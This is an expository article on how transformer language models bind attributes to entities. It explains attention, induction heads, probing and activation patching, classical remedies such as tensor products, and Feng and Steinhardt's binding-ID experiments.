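# The variable binding problem in transformer language models

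## What binding is and how a transformer processes a sentence

A language model that reads "the square is red, the circle is blue" has to keep track of which colour belongs to which shape. Binding means representing that an attribute (red) belongs to one entity (the square) and not to another in the same text (the circle). The binding problem is how a neural network does this. Psychologists have long studied the same problem in human vision. Nearly all language models use a type of neural network called a transformer, so for them the problem is how a transformer binds attributes to entities.

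To answer questions about a sentence, a model must remember more than which words it contains. "The square is red, the circle is blue" and "The square is blue, the circle is red" contain the same words, but the answer to "What colour is the square?" is different. *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) gives another example: "Alice lives in the capital city of France ..." If the model is asked which city Bob lives in, a list of the words doesn't show which person goes with which country, so Paris and Bangkok are equally good answers.

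If the text had mentioned only Alice and France, a model would not need binding, since it could name the capital of the only country in the text. Binding becomes necessary when a text mentions two or more things of the same kind, as most ordinary text does. *Slot Machines* (2026), a study of how models keep track of several entities, argues that a model without some form of binding could probably not hold a basic conversation. Binding is difficult because a network computes with vectors, and adding the vectors for "red", "square", "blue" and "circle" gives the same sum whichever colour goes with which shape.

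### The binding task

Researchers mostly study binding with short artificial texts. In the notation of Feng and Steinhardt, a context pairs $n$ entities $e_0, \dots, e_{n-1}$ with $n$ attributes $a_0, \dots, a_{n-1}$. A query names one entity, $e_k$, and the model should put high probability on the answer that matches $a_k$. In the Alice and Bob text, $n$ is 2, the entities are the people and the attributes are the countries. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, use texts such as "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie". Their queries can give Ann and ask for pie, or give pie and ask for Ann. They call the items that one clause binds together, such as Ann and pie, an entity group.

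In *Legible Failures* (2026), each text lists eight entities with one obligation each, followed by 64 random filler tokens and a query about one of the entities. The obligations come from a pool of 25 action words, so random guessing from the pool is correct 4 percent of the time. A model that retains which eight obligations occurred, but not which entity each belongs to, would score 12.5 percent by guessing among those eight, so only accuracy above 12.5 percent is evidence of binding.

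### Facts in the context and facts in the weights

A language model keeps information in its weights and its activations. The weights are numbers set during training, and they stay the same for every text. The activations are numbers the model computes anew for each text. Bob lives in Thailand in this text but may live in Peru in the next, so the binding has to be in the activations, as Feng and Steinhardt point out.

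Unlike bindings, facts learned in training are stored in the model's weights. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". The model continues with "Seattle", which the prompt doesn't mention. They traced such facts to the network's middle layers and inserted new ones, such as the Space Needle being in Paris, by changing the weights of a single layer. On a test set of 10,000 facts, the edited model gave the inserted answer 99.8 percent of the time. Such an edit carries over to every later text, whereas a binding should apply only to the text it comes from.

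Niu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Complementary Roles of Activation and Parametric Memory in Few-Shot Learning*, compared how well models recall facts from the context and from their weights. They invented words, attached facts to them, and showed 50 of these examples to four small models. With the examples in the context, all four models recalled the facts perfectly. After 2 or 20 steps of training on the examples, with the text removed, they recalled at most 5 percent, and 200 steps did not help the one model tested that way. This shows how much faster the context works, but not that weights store facts badly, because the training was much weaker than real pretraining. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) tested 13 models on facts from Wikipedia and found that when the strongest ones get a fact wrong, their weights have usually stored it but they fail to recall it, above all when the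 fact is rare or the question reverses its usual direction.

To answer the question about Bob, the model uses the context to link Bob to Thailand and its weights to link Thailand to Bangkok.

### How a transformer computes

The account below describes the decoder-only transformer. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) calls this the standard architecture of the GPT, Gemini and Claude models, though OpenAI has not disclosed the details of its recent GPT models.

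The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up a vector for each token, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds something to the vector at each token. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, call this running total the residual stream: the vector that the model keeps at each token and that every layer reads from and adds to. For token $i$ and layer $\ell$,

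$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

where $a$ comes from the layer's attention and $m$ from its MLP (multi-layer perceptron), a small network that processes the vector at each token separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final token into a probability for every possible next token.

Attention is the only part of a transformer that moves information from one token to another (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023, *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*). "Bob" and "Thailand" are different tokens, so any information that links them must pass through attention at some point.

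A layer has many attention heads working in parallel. Each head multiplies the vector at every token by three learned matrices, and so gets a query, a key and a value for that token. Roughly, the query encodes what to search for, the key encodes the properties that a search can match, and the value is the content that the head copies if the match succeeds. The head scores token $j$ for token $i$ by comparing query with key,

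$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

where $d$ is the length of these vectors. A function called the softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and the head adds the weighted mix of values to the residual stream at token $i$. If there were only two tokens to choose from, with scores of 4 and 1, the weights would be about 0.95 and 0.05, and nearly all the content would come from the first. Because keys and values come from different matrices, a head can find a token by one property and copy another. In principle it could search for "the thing that belongs to Bob" and bring back "Thailand".

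A token can draw information only from itself and earlier tokens. Comparing queries with keys does not by itself account for the tokens' positions, so the model needs a positional encoding, a signal that gives each token's place in the text. GPT-2 adds a position vector to each token's vector at the start. Many later models, including those Feng and Steinhardt studied, use rotary embeddings, which rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, so that the score also depends on the distance between the two tokens.

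In the Alice and Bob text, assuming each word is one token, the model computes the vector at "Alice" without access to "France" and does not update it later. That vector therefore cannot hold the information that Alice lives in France. At "France", the model can use information from earlier tokens. It might copy Alice's name there, or rely on an abstract label that it attaches to both tokens (a binding ID), or on the fact that both belong to the first pair mentioned. It can link "Bob" and "Thailand" in the same ways. All this happens before the question arrives, so the model has to store the pairs in a form that lets it answer a question about either person.

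At the end of the question, attention has to use "Bob" to find "Thailand" and retrieve the information needed for the answer, which may already include Bangkok. Geva and colleagues studied how GPT-2 and GPT-J recall facts from their weights. They found that the early MLPs add many of a subject's attributes to the vector at the token that names it, and that attention later extracts the relevant one. In the later layers, close to half of the 50 words that best matched the subject's vector were related to the subject. Each of their prompts concerned a single subject, so it is only a plausible guess that the early MLPs enrich "Thailand" in the same way when a text has two people in it.

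### Induction heads, the simplest lookup

The induction head is the best-known circuit that looks something up in the context. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines it by its behaviour, which is to make "B" more likely as the next token after a sequence "A B ... A". In the text "Ann pie Pete jam Ann", for example, an induction head makes "pie" more likely to come next.

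1. A head in an early layer copies information about each token into the token after it. The vector at "pie" now also carries "preceded by Ann".
2. At the second "Ann", the induction head in a later layer searches for a token preceded by "Ann". It finds "pie", copies it, and raises its probability.

The circuit needs two layers because "pie" and the second "Ann" have no information in common at the start, as *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains. One stage tags every token by the same local rule, and a later stage looks up the tag, a pattern that *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) calls "write-then-read". The rule works for any A and B, including pairs that never occurred together in training, so this is already a small case of binding.

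An induction head fails on the Alice and Bob text for two reasons. First, if it matches on "Bob", it predicts the next token, "lives", but "Thailand" comes seven tokens after the name. Matching on "capital city of" doesn't help either, because that phrase precedes both countries. Second, the right answer, Bangkok, does not appear in the text, so the head cannot copy it.

Olsson and colleagues suggested that large models have "fuzzy" induction heads, which match and complete similar patterns as well as identical ones, but their evidence for large models was mainly correlational. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) later found similar heads. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, they distinguished heads that copy single tokens from heads that copy the meaning of a whole word. They gave Llama-2-7b lists of words followed by their translations and disabled one group of heads at a time. Disabling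 the meaning-copying heads impaired translation but not literal copying. When the token-copying heads were disabled instead, the model could still translate but could no longer repeat nonsense strings. Two other models behaved similarly, but the results for token-copying heads were less clear in a third, Pythia-6.9b. Meaning-copying heads can handle an answer that changes form, but they still seem to retrieve the next item in a repeated pattern. This doesn't explain how a model connects "Bob" to "Thailand" when other words separate them.

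Plain induction heads may also contribute little in larger models. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, disabled heads in 12 models and measured accuracy on 19 tasks, each demonstrated in the prompt with ten examples. Four were binding tasks. In models with more than a billion weights, removing the pure induction heads lowered accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing "function vector" heads, which carry a compact encoding of the task, lowered it far more. These results are averages over all 19 tasks, so they are weak evidence about binding.

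### Linear probes and activation patching

Most of the evidence on how models bind comes from two tools. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict some property from a model's activations. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, write it as

$$\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$$

where $h$ is the activation vector, $W$ and $b$ are what the probe learns, and $g$ turns the result into a prediction. For example, one could collect a few thousand texts like the one about Alice and Bob, with random names and countries, and save the vector at each country. The probe's job is to tell whether the country belongs to the first person or the second. If it succeeds on texts outside its training set, the vectors contain that information in an easily readable form.

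The probe might just be picking up token position, since the second person's country also comes later in the text. A flexible enough probe can also find patterns in noise, so researchers train a second probe on random labels and compare the two probes' accuracy. Even when both explanations are ruled out, the result shows only that the information is decodable, not that the model uses it.

Activation patching, which many papers call an interchange intervention, tests whether a model uses the information in its activations. Researchers copy activations from a run on one text into a run on another and check whether the answer changes. Following the procedure of Feng and Steinhardt, one would run the model on the Alice and Bob text and also on a text in which Carol lives in the capital city of Italy and Dave in that of Japan. One would then replace the activations at "France" with those at "Italy",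 keep the rest of the first context frozen, and ask where Alice lives. If the model still answers "Paris", the activations at "France" had no effect on the answer. If it answers "Rome", they determine which country the model retrieves for Alice.

Meng and colleagues used a version of this to find where GPT-2 XL recalls its facts. They ran each prompt normally, then with random noise added to the subject's name, then with the noise and one activation vector restored from the normal run. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single vector in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points.

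Patching can mislead too. A vector carries everything the model has written at that token, such as the word, its position and perhaps a label, so a changed answer alone does not show which of these caused the change. Researchers can address this by choosing the two texts so that rival explanations predict different answers. An unchanged answer is also ambiguous, because the model may store a second copy of the information elsewhere. Probes and patching therefore work best together. For example, *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) first decoded the indices of entities and relations from the activations, then patched the same small subspace and found that the model's answers changed with it.

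## Why adding up features loses the pairing, and what counts as variable binding

Frank Rosenblatt illustrated how a sum of vectors loses the pairing in 1961, with a network of four neurons that von der Malsburg's review *Binding in Models of Perception and Brain Function* also describes. One neuron responds to a triangle anywhere in view and another to a square. A third responds to any object in the upper half of the visual field, and the fourth to any object in the lower half. An output neuron that should fire when there is a square in the upper half can only detect whether the "square" and "upper" neurons are both active. If a triangle is in the upper half and a square is in the lower half, all four neurons fire, so the output neuron fires when it shouldn't.

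The general argument has three premises:

1. Each feature has a fixed vector, which is the same whichever object has the feature.
2. The network represents a scene by adding up the vectors of all the features in it.
3. Addition gives the same total in any order and any grouping.

It follows that two scenes with the same features get the same vector, however the features go together. Take red = (1, 2), blue = (3, 1), square = (1, 1) and circle = (1, −1). A red square is then (2, 3) and a blue circle is (4, 0). A blue square is (4, 2) and a red circle is (2, 1). The four objects all have different codes, so a network that sees one object at a time has no difficulty. But the two scenes come out the same:

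$$(2,3) + (4,0) = (6,3) = (4,2) + (2,1)$$

No later layer can recover the pairing, because it receives (6, 3) in both cases. Longer vectors don't help, since the third premise holds for vectors of any length. Von der Malsburg named this problem the superposition catastrophe.

The argument is valid, so a network that binds variables must violate one of its premises. Before transformers, researchers proposed three main ways to do this.

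### Three classical remedies and their costs

The most obvious remedy is a separate unit for every conjunction: one for "red square", another for "blue square", and so on. The two scenes then activate different units. With 10 colours and 10 shapes, this takes 100 units instead of 20, which is feasible, but with six properties of 10 values each, it takes a million instead of 60. For the Alice and Bob text, a thousand names and 200 countries would need 200,000 units for the relation "lives in" alone. As von der Malsburg points out, the number of combinations grows faster than the number of neurons. The network would also have to relearn what it knows about red things for each shape, because the units for "red square" and "red circle" have nothing in common.

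A simpler approach labels each feature with a role. Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, considered a network that represents "John loves Mary" as a set of three features: John-as-agent, loves, and Mary-as-patient. This set rules out "Mary loves John". But if the network also has to represent that Bill hates Sally, the combined set is the same as for "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary". One could add finer features, such as being the one who loves Mary, but then the number of features approaches the number of sentences. The psychologist George Miller estimated that there are about as many well-formed twenty-word English sentences as there have been seconds in the history of the universe.

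Another idea is to bind features by timing. *The Correlation Theory of Brain Function* (von der Malsburg, 1981) argues that standard brain theory has no way to express relations between active cells, such as that two of them represent parts of the same object, and proposes correlated firing as the solution. The neurons for "red" and "square" fire together, and a few milliseconds later those for "blue" and "circle" fire together. Synchrony can group any set of features at once, including a combination that has never occurred before, without extra neurons.

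The groups of neurons have to fire in turn, so only a few fit into the fraction of a second in which people react. That may be tolerable, since human working memory seems to hold only about three to nine objects. The survey *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) raises two further difficulties. If both objects are red, the neuron for "red" has to fire with both groups, which makes the groups harder to tell apart. And networks of spiking neurons are not differentiable, so the gradient-based methods that train today's networks don't work on them. Some researchers replaced the timing with an angle attached to each neuron's activity, which solves the training problem but requires unusual neurons.

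The third remedy stays closest to ordinary vector arithmetic. Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, kept addition for combining objects but used multiplication to bind the features within each one. He called the two things to be bound a filler and a role. Their tensor product, written $f \otimes r$, is the table of every number in $f$ times every number in $r$. With colours as fillers and shapes as roles, the first scene becomes

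$$\text{red} \otimes \text{square} + \text{blue} \otimes \text{circle} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 3 & -3 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & -2 \\ 3 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

and the scene with the colours swapped becomes

$$\text{blue} \otimes \text{square} + \text{red} \otimes \text{circle} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 3 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 2 & -2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 2 \\ 3 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

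The two tables differ, so the pairing survives. To find the colour of the square in the first scene, multiply the table by the vector for "square":

$$\begin{pmatrix} 4 & -2 \\ 3 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 4 \end{pmatrix} = 2 \times \text{red}$$

The factor 2 is the squared length of "square", and dividing by it leaves exactly red. Blue drops out because the vectors for "square" and "circle" are orthogonal, so their dot product is zero. The same multiplication on the second table gives (6, 2), which is twice blue.

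If two role vectors are similar, reading out the filler of one also picks up part of the other's filler. With circle = (1, 0) instead, the first scene's table would be (4, 1) over (3, 2), and reading it with "square" would give red plus half of blue. Smolensky proved that the size of this error depends on the angle between the two role vectors. He also showed that as long as no role vector is a weighted sum of the others, each role has an "unbinding" vector that recovers its filler exactly. For "square", that vector is (0, 1).

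Tensor products also get large quickly. A filler of 1,000 numbers and a role of 1,000 numbers make a table of a million numbers. Exact recovery with $n$ roles requires role vectors of at least $n$ numbers. The method also depends on choosing the right roles. Suppose a network stores the letter pairs "ab" and "cd" together, using the roles "first letter" and "second letter". It records that a and c are first letters and b and d are second letters, but "ad" and "cb" would produce the same record. Giving a the role "comes before b" removes the ambiguity. Fodor and Pylyshyn found the same problem with John-as-agent. Marking each item's kind does not record which items go together, because that requires a mark that differs from one pair to the next.

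### People make binding errors too

The argument matters more because there is good evidence that brains code features separately. When an experimenter briefly flashes a display of blue As and red Bs, with a masking pattern before and after, people often report a blue B or a red A. Anne Treisman and Hilary Schmidt first observed these errors, called illusory conjunctions, in 1982. According to *Illusory conjunctions and the cerebral hemispheres*, which describes this display, they are more common than reports of a feature that wasn't there, such as a green A. So viewers often register the right colours and letters but combine them wrongly, as one would expect if the visual system detects colour and shape separately and then has to join them.

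Treisman and Gelade (1980), in *A Feature-Integration Theory of Attention*, proposed that joining features takes attention, so people must attend to objects one at a time whenever they need a conjunction of features to tell them apart. (Attention here means the psychological kind, not the operation in a transformer.) Conjunction errors are real, but their cause is still in dispute. In the 1982 experiment, they outnumbered feature errors only when viewers' attention was under load. But the study *Illusory conjunctions* points out that the load coincided with changes in how long the display lasted, how sure viewers could be of where to look, and how soon they reported what they saw. Henderson and McClelland (2020), in *Intrusions into the shadow of attention*, present new evidence that the standard explanation needs revision. Models that read images also make binding errors when several objects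 share features.

### Systematicity

Beyond criticising feature sets, Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted to show that the mind is not a connectionist network, meaning a network of simple units that only excite or inhibit one another. Their best-known argument starts from the fact that any native speaker who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John", whereas a tourist who memorised a phrase book might know only one of the two. Fodor and Pylyshyn call this property of native speakers' understanding systematicity, and they think it holds for thought as well as language.

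They argue that the two thoughts have the same parts in a different arrangement, so anyone who has the parts and can arrange them can think both. A connectionist network, as they describe it, has no such parts. A unit for "A and B" can cause a unit for "A" to fire, but does not contain it. Nothing in the design therefore guarantees that a network able to represent John loving the girl can also represent the girl loving John. They allowed that a network could be used to build a symbol-processing machine, but said the symbols would then explain the thinking, with the network serving only as hardware.

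They picked this argument partly because connectionists had already rejected a related one, which relied on the unlimited number of sentences that people can in principle understand. David Rumelhart and James McClelland had replied that people can hardly process "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved", so a model of the mind need not handle unlimited nesting. That reply does not work against the argument from systematicity, which relies on short, easy sentences.

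Tensor products began as an answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn. A tensor product code uses the same vector for John whether he loves or is loved, and changes only the role vector, so the two thoughts share their parts. The obvious objection is that this merely builds a symbol system out of vectors. *Systematicity redux* describes the dilemma that a connectionist theory either fails to explain systematicity or explains it by implementing a "language of thought", in which case it is no alternative to one. Smolensky answered that symbols can usefully describe what a network represents even if the network doesn't process them one rule at a time. Many weak constraints can instead act on the whole vector in parallel.

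This dispute matters little for the binding problem, because one still has to find out how a network stores the pairs, whether or not it "merely" implements symbols. A more relevant weakness of Smolensky's reply is that he designed the tensor product code by hand. The code proves that a network can be systematic, but not that training will make it so, and he thought the learning methods of 1990 were too weak to find such codes for language.

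Greff and colleagues agree that neural networks generalise too little because they lack symbol-like entities, but they want to fix this inside the network rather than attach a symbolic program to it. They attribute the problem to the architecture and weights, which largely determine how information flows and are fixed once training ends, so a network can't regroup information to suit each input. They divide the problem into segregation (splitting the input into entities), representation (keeping the entities' features apart) and composition (relating the entities to one another in new ways). Dividing text into tokens does much of the segregation in advance, so a language model mainly faces the other two.

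They also require that whatever keeps two objects apart must not depend on what the objects are, and this requirement has held up well. A network that separates objects by category, for instance, cannot keep two objects of the same category apart. Their general verdict on neural networks, from 2020, has held up less well.

### Does the argument apply to transformers?

Taken literally, the argument does not apply to transformers, because its second premise is false for them. The words "square", "red", "circle" and "blue" each have their own residual stream. Attention also partly avoids the fixed routing that Greff and colleagues criticized, since the attention weights depend on the text as well as on training. They list self-attention among the methods that give each object its own storage place.

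But keeping the four vectors in separate places still doesn't record which colour goes with which shape. Suppose an attention head at the end of "What colour is the square?" attends to the colours. If it gives red and blue the same weight, it copies half of each, and this sum again loses the pairing. To copy only red, it needs information at "red" that matches the square and not the circle.

A transformer needs word order to recover which colour goes with which shape. Without positional encoding, and with every token able to draw on every other, it would give the same answer about the square's colour for "The square is red, the circle is blue" and for the version with the colours swapped, because both contain the same tokens. The superposition argument would apply to it in full. Real models avoid this because they have positional information, and a decoder-only model also gets some from the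 rule that tokens draw only on earlier ones. The model must still use that information to determine that "red", the fourth word, belongs to the square.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, tested how much depends on having many vectors. They worked with vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and keep a vector for each patch, plus one summary vector for the image. Their feature code $F$ lists which features are present anywhere in the scene, and their object code $O$ lists which objects are present. They define the binding information in a representation $Z$, over and above what the features alone explain, as

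$$I(O; Z \mid F)$$

which is the number of bits that $Z$ adds about the objects once the features are known. If the only possible scenes were the two with a square and a circle, equally likely, $F$ would be the same for both and there would be exactly one bit to learn. The vector (6, 3) provides zero bits, and either tensor product table provides the full bit.

They estimated such quantities by training probes on the activations. In scenes with several objects, the summary vector held less than half of the binding information, while the full set of patch vectors held nearly all of it, so spreading a scene over many vectors helps a great deal. The summary vector still held some binding information, so it is not a plain sum of features, which would hold none. Most of this information was quadratic, meaning that reading it involves multiplying pairs of numbers in the vector, as one might expect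 if the network multiplies features together somewhere. However, these are image models, and the evidence comes only from probes.

### From association to variable binding

A model can answer a question about a pair correctly without binding anything. Training links "tomato" with "red" because the words often occur together. This association gives the right answer for "The tomato is red, the plum is blue" but the wrong one if the colours are swapped. Variable binding requires a general operation that works for any entity and any value. The literature suggests four signs of it.

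The binding operation should be independent of content, so whatever marks Bob and Thailand as a pair should be able to mark Carol and Italy just as well. *Do Transformers know symbolic rules, and would we know if they did?* (Buder-Gröndahl, Guo and Asokan, 2022) explains this independence with two rules. "Map a to a and b to b" refers to particular inputs, whereas "map any input to itself" does not. A system that only ever receives a and b behaves identically under both rules, so its behaviour on familiar inputs can't show which one it follows.

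Variable binding should also extend to pairings that never occurred in training. A model that can represent Ann loving pie and Pete loving jam should also be able to represent Ann loving jam, a property called systematicity. Passing this test is necessary for variable binding but doesn't prove it. If the model's vectors for "jam" and "pie" are similar, what it learned about one will partly carry over to the other, even without a general rule.

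A variable can change its value, so a binding should allow reassignment. If Bob lives in Thailand and then moves to Peru, the model should answer that he lives in Peru, and Alice's country should not change. But new associations tend to add to old ones instead of replacing them. Even with tensor products, if one adds Peru ⊗ Bob to a table that already contains Thailand ⊗ Bob, reading out Bob's country gives the sum of the two. Reassignment therefore requires removing the old binding or giving the new one priority. It also requires keeping track of an entity while its properties change, as a reader does when a prince in a fairy tale turns into a frog.

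The most demanding criterion for variable binding is indirection, where the value of one variable is another variable. In the program "x = 7, y = x", finding the value of y means looking up y, getting x, and then looking up x. The sentence "Bob lives in the same country as Alice" has the same structure. The result of the first lookup has to serve as the search term for the second. Smolensky saw it as one of the merits of tensor products that a value bound to one variable can itself act as a variable. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a small transformer on chains of up to four such assignments.

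In practice, a model may have some of these four marks without the others. For example, it may handle new pairings well and still fail when Bob moves. So it is usually more informative to say which marks a model has than whether it "has variable binding".

### An early test with swapped vocabularies

In 2022, *Do Transformers use variable binding?* tested BERT and RoBERTa, two transformers that read a whole text at once instead of left to right. The method was to teach a model a rule with one set of symbols and test it with another, so that memorised associations would not help. The researchers withdrew the paper that March because of an implementation error, so its results don't count as evidence. The paper by Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues kept this design but used T5, a transformer with one part that reads the input and another that writes the output.

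They split 20 letters into two sets of ten and trained T5 on four tasks. In one, the model had to generate a copy or a reversal of a string, depending on the instruction. The other three were classification tasks: deciding whether one string was a copy or a reversal of another, whether a string was a palindrome, and whether any letter occurred twice.

In the easier test, T5 was trained on one set of letters and tested on the other. Its accuracy was between 88 and 100 percent on every task. In the harder test, each answer had its own set of letters during training. For example, all palindromes might use the first set and all non-palindromes the second. The test then swapped the sets, so a model that had learned "these letters mean palindrome" would get nearly everything wrong. T5 did so on the three classification tasks, scoring between 0 and 10 percent where guessing would give 50, but it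 scored 72 to 75 percent on the writing task.

When 1 percent of the training examples broke the pattern, T5 could tell copies from reversals at least 94 percent of the time. With 10 percent, it could also recognise palindromes about 90 percent of the time. It never got above 30 percent on repeated letters.

The failures don't necessarily show that T5 can't learn the rule, since a model may not learn a rule when something easier works. During training the letters predicted the answer perfectly, so nothing favored the rule over the shortcut. Even with 10 percent exceptions, the shortcut was right nine times out of ten. To explain the gap between writing and classifying, the researchers suggest that when T5 writes a string, it can use the input and its own output as an external memory, looking up one position at a time and copying whatever is there. A classifier has to do all the steps internally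 in one pass.

The successes are ambiguous as well. T5's original training had included all the letters, so they were new only to the task. The model might detect that two letters are the same by comparing their vectors number by number, which works for any letters without a stored rule about variables. Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues regarded this as a general flaw in such experiments. Success at a task that a rule describes shows that a model has learned the rule only if it could not have succeeded otherwise, and nobody had established that. They saw no reliable way to tell from inputs and outputs alone whether a model had learned the rule, and thought it would probably take an analysis of the algorithm that the network runs.

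## Binding IDs: abstract labels shared by an entity and its attribute

A year after that paper, Feng and Steinhardt looked for the binding algorithm inside pretrained language models. They proposed that a model binds an entity to its attribute by giving both the same abstract label, called a binding ID. In their account, the label marks the two as a pair but carries no information about what either one is.

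For the text in which Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in that of Thailand, the proposal has four steps:

1. The model gives each pair a label that does not depend on the words in it. With two pairs, the labels are 0 and 1.
2. The activations at each name encode the person and the label: Alice with 0, Bob with 1.
3. The activations at each country encode the country and the label: France with 0, Thailand with 1.
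4. When a question names Bob, the model retrieves the attribute that has the same label as Bob, which is Thailand.

Let $Z_{E_k}$ be the activations at the $k$-th entity and $Z_{A_k}$ those at the $k$-th attribute, counting from 0 and taking all layers together. The hypothesis is that two binding functions, $\Gamma_E(e, k)$ and $\Gamma_A(a, k)$, describe everything in these activations that affects the model's answers. One could then replace the activations at "France" with $\Gamma_A(\text{France}, 0)$ without changing any of those answers. The activations may contain other information, such as traces of Alice's name, but it should not affect the answers.

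### Two predictions

In the text about Carol in Italy and Dave in Japan, the activations at "Italy" should be $\Gamma_A(\text{Italy}, 0)$. Replacing the activations at "France" with these would change the country but leave the label at 0, the same as Alice's, so the model should place Alice in Rome. Feng and Steinhardt call this property factorizability. It would fail if the model had stored the owner's name at each country, because the copied activations would then hold "Italy, belongs to Carol" and a search for Alice's country would find no match.

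The other prediction is position independence. If the model finds countries by their labels, it shouldn't matter where in the text the activations are. Swapping the positions of "Alice" and "Bob" without changing their activations would leave Alice with label 0, so the answer should still be "Paris". A model that looked for the country a few tokens after the name would answer "Bangkok".

### Testing factorizability

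Feng and Steinhardt ran most of their tests on LLaMA-30b, a model from Meta with about 30 billion weights, using 100 random texts of this kind. They copied activations from a second text at one name, one country, or both. For names, they always copied the activations at two tokens, because the token after the name also held the label.

The results matched the prediction. Copying "Italy" over "France" made Rome the likely answer for Alice and left Bob's answer unchanged. Copying both Carol and Italy into the first text made the model answer Rome for Carol and give all four cities roughly equal probability for Alice. So the model had no usable second copy of Alice's pairing elsewhere in the context, though such copies are the usual worry with patching.

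The method works only when the information is in a few known tokens. In another task, the attribute is a short biography from which the model must infer the person's occupation. Copying the name still worked, but copying the first token of the biography did not, because the relevant information is spread over many tokens.

### Moving a token without changing it

Testing position independence takes a trick that depends on rotary embeddings. As Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024), in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, explain, this encoding splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. The fastest pair turns by one radian per token and the slowest, in the standard setting, by about a ten-thousandth of a radian. If $R$ is the rotation for one step, the score between tokens $i$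 and $j$, leaving out the division by $\sqrt{d}$, becomes

$$s_{ij} = (R^i q_i) \cdot (R^j k_j) = q_i^{\top} R^{\,j-i} k_j$$

Every layer applies these rotations inside its attention and does not add them to the residual stream. An experimenter can therefore give a key the rotation for a different position $j^*$ without changing the residual stream vector. The attention heads then process the token as if it were at $j^*$. This would not work in GPT-2, which adds its position vectors to the residual stream at the start.

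Feng and Steinhardt moved the two names past each other one token at a time. If "Alice" were token 20 and "Bob" token 29, the first step would put them at 21 and 28, and the last step at 29 and 20. They then did the same with the countries. If token position had carried the binding, a full exchange should have reversed the answers. Moving the names changed almost nothing, while moving the countries had a small, gradual effect. The later a country's apparent position, the more probable its capital became, whichever person the question was about.

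### The bias towards later attributes

Feng and Steinhardt treat this drift as a bias rather than part of the binding, because it favours the later country for both questions. They correct for it with a measure called median-calibrated accuracy. They subtract each answer's median log probability, taken over all texts and both questions, from its log probability, then check which candidate answer scores highest.

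Suppose, with invented numbers, that Paris has a log probability of −1.2 and Bangkok −1.0 when the question is about Alice, and −3.0 and −0.3 when it is about Bob. Bangkok scores higher both times. The medians are −2.1 for Paris and −0.65 for Bangkok. After subtracting them, Paris scores higher for Alice (0.9 against −0.35) and Bangkok scores higher for Bob (0.35 against −0.9). The correction doesn't use the right answers, so it can't supply a binding that the activations lack. But it makes the model look better than it would in ordinary use, where it would favor Bangkok both times. The paper also describes another remedy, which is to give all the countries the same apparent position.

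The cause of the bias is less clear. Feng and Steinhardt suggest that rotary embeddings reduce attention to distant tokens, which would disadvantage the earlier country. Barbero and colleagues argue that this decay holds only under special conditions, such as when queries and keys are identical constant vectors. With random vectors, the expected score is zero at every distance, and for any query and distance there is a key that makes attention peak at that distance. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) does derive a decay from rotary embeddings, but it is small, and the growing influence of earlier tokens counteracts it over several layers. Whatever its cause, the bias doesn't undermine the test of binding, because it was far too weak to reverse the pairing.

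### Do the two properties imply binding IDs?

Feng and Steinhardt argue informally that any model with both properties must use binding IDs. The first part of their argument constructs the binding functions. They get $\Gamma_E(\text{Alice}, 1)$ by taking any text in which Alice is the second person mentioned and saving the activations at her name. Factorizability guarantees that these activations work in any other text of the same kind.

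The second part shows that the model pairs things by label. Start with the activations of an ordinary text and use factorizability to make Bob and France the first pair and Alice and Thailand the second:

$$\Gamma_E(\text{Bob}, 0),\quad \Gamma_A(\text{France}, 0),\quad \Gamma_E(\text{Alice}, 1),\quad \Gamma_A(\text{Thailand}, 1)$$

The model will place Alice in Bangkok. Now exchange the positions of the two names:

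$$\Gamma_E(\text{Alice}, 1),\quad \Gamma_A(\text{France}, 0),\quad \Gamma_E(\text{Bob}, 0),\quad \Gamma_A(\text{Thailand}, 1)$$

Position independence implies that the answers stay the same. Alice is now next to France, but the model still pairs her with Thailand because they share a label. The same reasoning applies to every other arrangement of two pairs.

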